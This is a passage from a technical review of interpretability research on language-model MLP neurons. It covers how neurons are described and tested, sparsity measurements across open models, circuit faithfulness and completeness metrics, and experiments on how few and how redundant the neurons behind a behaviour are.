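The second test is the most informative because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. A correlation score could be high even if the description were wrong on the tokens that matter most. The first test is easier to pass than the 95% figure suggests, because random text is rarely about Colorado, and a judge could pass without knowing whether the neuron also activates on Utah. If few passages activate the neuron, even a judge this accurate would be wrong about most of the passages it flagged in ordinary text.

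Tigges and colleagues make a more limited claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic and say their results do not mean "that every neuron means one thing".

### Judging a neuron by its output

In the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This changes what counts as polysemantic, because a neuron adds the same vector or its opposite no matter which text activates it. It can contribute two unrelated concepts at once only if the vector promotes both.

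To read the vectors, they used a method called the J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike a direct comparison with the token vectors, the J-lens includes the typical effect of later layers. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the stream at the final layer moves, and averages the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer. If *U* holds the token vectors and *v* is a neuron's output vector, then

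readout = *U* *J* *v*

Suppose the token vectors for "Paris" and "France" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron adds (1, 0). A direct reading gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "France" a score of 0. If later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "Paris" 0.2 and "France" 0.9. Because *J* is an average, the J-lens reading can still be wrong for a particular prompt.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

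This answers part of the case against neurons, but it changes the question from what activates a neuron to what the neuron promotes. The two Johns share only a name, so the neuron promotes a word, and the label "John" wouldn't help anyone predict which texts activate it. The output label is what a researcher needs to steer a model, but detecting a topic requires knowing about the inputs.

Second, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is consistent with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that many layers partly reverse the previous layer's output, since one layer can cancel another's output only if both use the same directions. If representations changed from layer to layer, researchers would have to relearn what each direction means at every depth.

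Third, Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed over many neurons but still readable. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as critics of knowledge neurons would expect. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several paths that a person could follow. This separates whether a fact is distributed from whether it is readable, which people debating knowledge neurons often conflated. The strength of the evidence depends on how loosely one judges "related", since many neurons could pass as related to a fact about Dublin, including those for Ireland, cities, rivers and novelists.

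*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which replaced neurons as the unit of analysis.

### Replies about size, architecture and data

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use every MLP neuron for every token. For each model, inneratom-ai found how many of the strongest activations it had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

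In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
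| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Judging by the share, a typical neuron is more selective in a larger model. The number indicates how many descriptions a researcher would have to read to account for a whole prediction, and 286,000 per token is too many for anyone to read. The comparison also puts large models at a slight disadvantage. They usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase allows a smaller absolute rise. A loss of 3 may rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 by only 0.058.

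Some of the sparsity in the original result comes from Tigges and colleagues leaving the model's shared expert out of their count. This expert processes every token, and they kept all of its neurons. Counting these neurons, inneratom-ai calculated that the original rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it needed to keep 12%.

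A mixture-of-experts architecture may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If these are mostly computer code, the neuron's strongest activations will be on code, even if it would respond to many other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

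Evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared twelve models and found that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when the model uses few experts at once. Cammarata's audits found the two designs roughly similar. If the first result is right, the findings from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may overstate how interpretable dense models are.

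None of inneratom-ai's measurements test whether neurons have one meaning. A neuron could be active on only one token in a thousand and still respond to unrelated things, or be active on half of all tokens and respond only to French text.

A forum post from November 14 raises an objection closer to that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the value of the Goodfire results depends on the texts behind them. Safety researchers most need explanations for behaviour nobody has seen before, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes testing the descriptions on several kinds of unusual text:

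- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- rare tokens that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get around safety training

One simple standard for an explanation of a neuron is whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. There is some evidence that descriptions meet this standard, since they can be used to write text that is outside the range of the corpus and activates the neuron unusually strongly. But this tests only whether the neuron activates where the description predicts, not whether it stays inactive on strange text that the description doesn't cover.

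### Describable when strongly active

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different activations. Suppose that, across 10,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 5 on 100 tokens that are all about Colorado, has an activation of 0.2 on 3,000 others that have nothing in common, and is inactive on the rest.

How well the label "Colorado" fits the neuron depends on how one measures its activations. The label fits all of the strong activations, but only 3% of all activations above zero, which is what Huang and colleagues counted. The 3,000 weak activations of 0.2 add up to 600 and the 100 strong activations of 5 add up to 500, so the weak ones make up 55% of the total. Squaring the activations first gives more weight to large ones and reduces the weak activations' share to 5%.

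The 2026 studies give good evidence that most neurons are like the Colorado neuron, in that a short description fits their strong activations and the model depends mostly on those. This is a weaker claim than that each neuron has one meaning. It is enough for using a neuron as a detector, which can ignore everything below a threshold, but not always for an intervention. Zeroing the Colorado neuron also removes 3,000 small contributions to text about other things, and zeroing a thousand such neurons removes three million.

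The count also depends on how broad a description may be. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the words "related to". They asked whether a neuron for "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should activate on a question mark. If it should, the neuron can respond to several things and still fit the description. If not, the same neuron may count as polysemantic. Many neurons counted as having two meanings would count as having one if a label like "regions of the United States" were allowed.

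A study could settle more of this by fixing these choices in advance. Raters would see samples from a neuron's whole range of activations, drawn from several kinds of text. They would judge random directions in the same way, without knowing which samples came from neurons. They would also commit to a description before seeing the cases that test it. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

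## How many neurons a behaviour needs

Most behaviours depend on several neurons, so describing one neuron rarely explains a whole behaviour. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour on a given task. They need a standard for when a circuit accounts for the behaviour before they can say how small it can be.

### Faithfulness and completeness

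The usual standard compares four runs of the model. Let *m* measure the behaviour, for example as the lead in logits of the right verb over the wrong one:

- *m*(all) comes from the normal run.
- *m*(none) comes from a run with every neuron ablated.
- *m*(circuit) comes from a run with every neuron outside the circuit ablated.
- *m*(rest) comes from a run with only the circuit's neurons ablated.

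Averaged over the test prompts, these give two scores:

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the right verb normally leads the wrong one by 5 logits. The lead is 1 with every neuron ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working, and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9, and its completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1.

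Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness whether it is necessary. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the full lead alone, each group has a faithfulness of 1. Each also has a completeness of 1, because removing one group leaves the other to produce the full lead.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used these scores to study subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came in pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the model's units, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. They then tested the resulting model on 40 new pairs.

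Earlier comparisons with SAEs measured each MLP layer's output, after the down projection. When the researchers instead measured neuron activations, before the down projection, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. For example, suppose one neuron carries the difference between singular and plural, and its output vector is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.4), with four entries instead of the thousands in a real model. A circuit then needs one unit before the projection and four after it.

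Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when integrated gradients were used for ranking. Relevance patching (RelP) removed this difference. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but simplifies the backward pass, which computes the gradients. It treats three quantities as constants: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) in Swish. Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as in a gated neuron, RelP also halves the gradient to each.

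Suppose a neuron's gate input is 2 and its linear input is 3, so its activation is Swish(2) × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient and adding the results gives 11.8, more than twice the activation. RelP gives each input a score of 2.64, and the two add up to 5.28, so the total doesn't grow as the scores pass back through the layers. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this study.

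With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers tested the circuits by ablation in the original model, so a poor approximation in the backward pass would have lowered the scores. The circuit contains about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, and the number of distinct neurons may be lower than 200, because the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

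However, 200 neurons are enough only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The attention layers kept working, and the ablated neurons were fixed at their average activations, which preserve much of what the sentences have in common. inneratom-ai's measurements showed that preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons.

A small number of neurons can also have many connections. When the researchers kept the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

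### From Dallas to Austin

The same study traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. The researchers used automatic descriptions of these neurons to pick 23 with especially clear meanings, which they sorted into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

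They then multiplied each group's activations by a single factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. This is good evidence that the group helps identify the state, since general damage would be unlikely to produce another capital.

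The researchers chose the 23 neurons for being easy to understand and left out the other 234 in the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The "say a capital" group includes the single neuron that could often switch the answer from the capital to the state.

### Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay includes a similar demonstration in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. When asked a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, the model answered "Scar". Goodfire traced the answer and found a group of 18 neurons associated with the film. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

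Removing 18 random neurons didn't change the answer, but that doesn't establish whether all 18 of the chosen neurons were needed or whether a different group would have worked as well. According to Yavuz, the essay doesn't report how Goodfire chose the size of the group or what values replaced the activations.

### Twelve neurons that don't know the capital

In November 2026, Yavuz addressed these questions by testing every subset of a group. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to test.

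In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, six for their measured effect when zeroed and six for their estimated effect. Zeroing all 12 lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

The group also looked like a real mechanism by other common standards. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings. When Yavuz zeroed the group on ten new questions, the lead fell by 24%.

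Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead changed by about 1% or less. Like the supposed Paris neuron in the earlier example, these neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. There is no evidence that they carry information about a particular country.

In hindsight, the group's success on new questions was a warning sign, because neurons that identified Paris should have mattered less when the answer was Stockholm. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

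### Changing "Scar" to "Simba" in small models

The second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz kept only questions where a model got both steps and the combined question right, and where the final answer's logit was at least 1 higher than the bridge's.

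For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and patched 12 neurons' activations from that run into the run on the full question. In the table, an answer "flips" if the bridge gets a higher logit than the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
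| Written answer began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two separate subsets that each flipped the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone.

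These neurons were more closely tied to the question than those in the capital experiment. Applied to other two-step questions, with activations from those questions' own first steps, the same neurons lowered the right answer's lead by only 9% to 18%. On their own question, they lowered it by 152% to 189%. (A fall of more than 100% means the bridge has overtaken the right answer.)

But activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the lead, by 85% to 92%. So roughly half the effect doesn't require information about the bridge, and may come from removing information about the right answer.

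As with the shared arithmetic neurons, patching may just carry over a finished answer, in this case "Simba" from the simpler question. The experiment shows how few neurons can redirect the answer, but it doesn't show that they perform the first step of the reasoning when the model answers the full question. Goodfire's experiment avoids this problem because it removed neurons instead of copying activations from another run.

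### Why confident answers have fewer alternatives

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit was less than 4 above the bridge's, but in 4 of the 13 where the gap was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative.

Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose patching any of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit and the effects add up. If the lead is 2.5 logits, any three neurons can flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into four separate sets that each work. If the lead is 6.5 logits, flipping the answer takes seven of the same 12 neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two.

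In the real models, the neurons' effects were close to additive. On average, a subset had about 20% less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted clearly. The alternative subsets may therefore be different parts of one large pool of contributing neurons rather than separate mechanisms.

Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale. There were at most 11 questions per model, and the largest model was about a nineteenth the size of Goodfire's. The selection method favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss neurons that work only in combination. Each question had only one random set for comparison, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt. In the second experiment, rounding errors of up to 0.5 logits could hide small interactions. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute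 that result.

### Six neurons that vote

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), a larger study from Goodfire, found redundancy in a group of neurons that had not been selected for a single question. Shilov, Fel and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution scores on each prompt. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, divided the resulting network into groups, and tested the groups on 10 million new prompts.

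One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". (The " an" neuron in GPT-2 instead predicts the article itself.) On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", the model's top word had an average probability of 0.57. Zeroing the six neurons changed that probability by an average of 0.42. Zeroing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping these six and four that matter on a large share of all prompts, changed it by an average of only 0.08.

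The researchers also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They still zeroed the layers' other neurons, except for the four general ones. The table shows how far the predictions moved from normal, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. Neuron A, the strongest, is in layer 14, B is in layer 5 and C is in layer 12.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
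| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| A and B | 0.07 |
| B and C | about 0.2 |
| A alone | 0.68 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Neuron A does more on its own than any other neuron, yet removing only A has almost no effect. A researcher who zeroed neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six matters.

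By contrast, removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Most predictions have no known group of this kind, since groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between groups reduced this share from 9.9% to 2.9%, so most of the successes are not due to chance. The share fell to 3.3% when a single group had to account for at least 12 layers.

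An AI model classified the groups, and its labels may be unreliable. It assigned 42% of them to common phrases such as "each other" and only 4% to retrieval and computation. The small groups found so far are therefore weak evidence of how many neurons facts or reasoning need. The method also examined only the last token of each prompt, and the researchers caution that it may have missed some groups.

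### How few units can switch on a task

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026) studies how few units it takes to make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't explain. Its units are coordinates of attention-head outputs rather than MLP neurons, so its counts aren't directly comparable with those above.

The researchers gave three models single words or short texts without instructions. In one task, the model had to translate an English word into French, and in another it had to pick out the fruit from a list of three words. They chose up to 64 units, less than 0.1% of those available, and added a fixed amount to each one's activation. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, with 64 units. "Estimated effect" means they chose the units with a single gradient calculation, and "refined" means they repeatedly adjusted the choice of units and the amount added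 to each.

| Tasks and method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not in the prompt: no change | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Answer not in the prompt: estimated effect | 66 | 53 | 72 |
| Answer not in the prompt: refined | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| Answer in the prompt: no change | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Answer in the prompt: estimated effect | 73 | 65 | 74 |
| Answer in the prompt: refined | 98 | 98 | 96 |

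For many tasks, 4 to 32 units were enough. The number depends on the search as well as the model, since refinement selected a partly different set of units and achieved more with the same number. Some of the units with the best estimated effects actually made the right answer less likely. Unlike in Yavuz's experiments, pairs of units also interacted noticeably, so the best amount to add to one depended on how much the researchers added to the other.

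The location of the units was flexible too. With 64 or more units, the researchers got good results by intervening on just one layer, but with fewer, spreading the units over several layers worked much better. Since units in one layer or in many can switch on the task, no unique set of units is responsible for it.

These experiments test only whether the units are sufficient. They might not be necessary when a model performs the task normally, from worked examples. Some units also seem to have general functions. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B towards 150 text concepts, using a set of 256 units for each, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets.

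### "Necessary" and "the neurons responsible"

When neurons are redundant, a group can be necessary even though none of its members is. Suppose three neurons each add 1 logit to the right answer's lead, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.5. Any two of the neurons are sufficient for the right answer, so no single neuron is necessary, but the model gets the answer wrong if two are removed.

"The neurons responsible" could then mean all three neurons, because they all contribute, or any two, because two are enough. It could also mean the neurons found in every sufficient set, and here there are none. A claim that a behaviour depends on 18 neurons is therefore unclear until the researchers say which meaning they intend.

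In the example, any two of the three pairs share a neuron, but no neuron belongs to all three. So although every two subsets that flipped the answer shared a neuron in nine of Yavuz's more confident cases, this overlap doesn't establish that any one neuron was indispensable.

Other researchers have found the same ambiguity in whole circuits. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who enumerated the possible circuits in small networks trained on toy tasks and found several that reproduced the same behaviour. Yavuz also cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. In one of these, no single connection was necessary.

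Yavuz recommends that researchers who report an important group of neurons also report the sizes of the subsets that suffice, the right answer's original lead, and the result of a content-matched control.

Redundancy also makes a behaviour easier to produce than to remove. If ten neurons each add 1 logit and the rest of the model subtracts 1.5, two neurons are enough to produce the right answer, but a developer has to remove nine to prevent it. This may partly explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.
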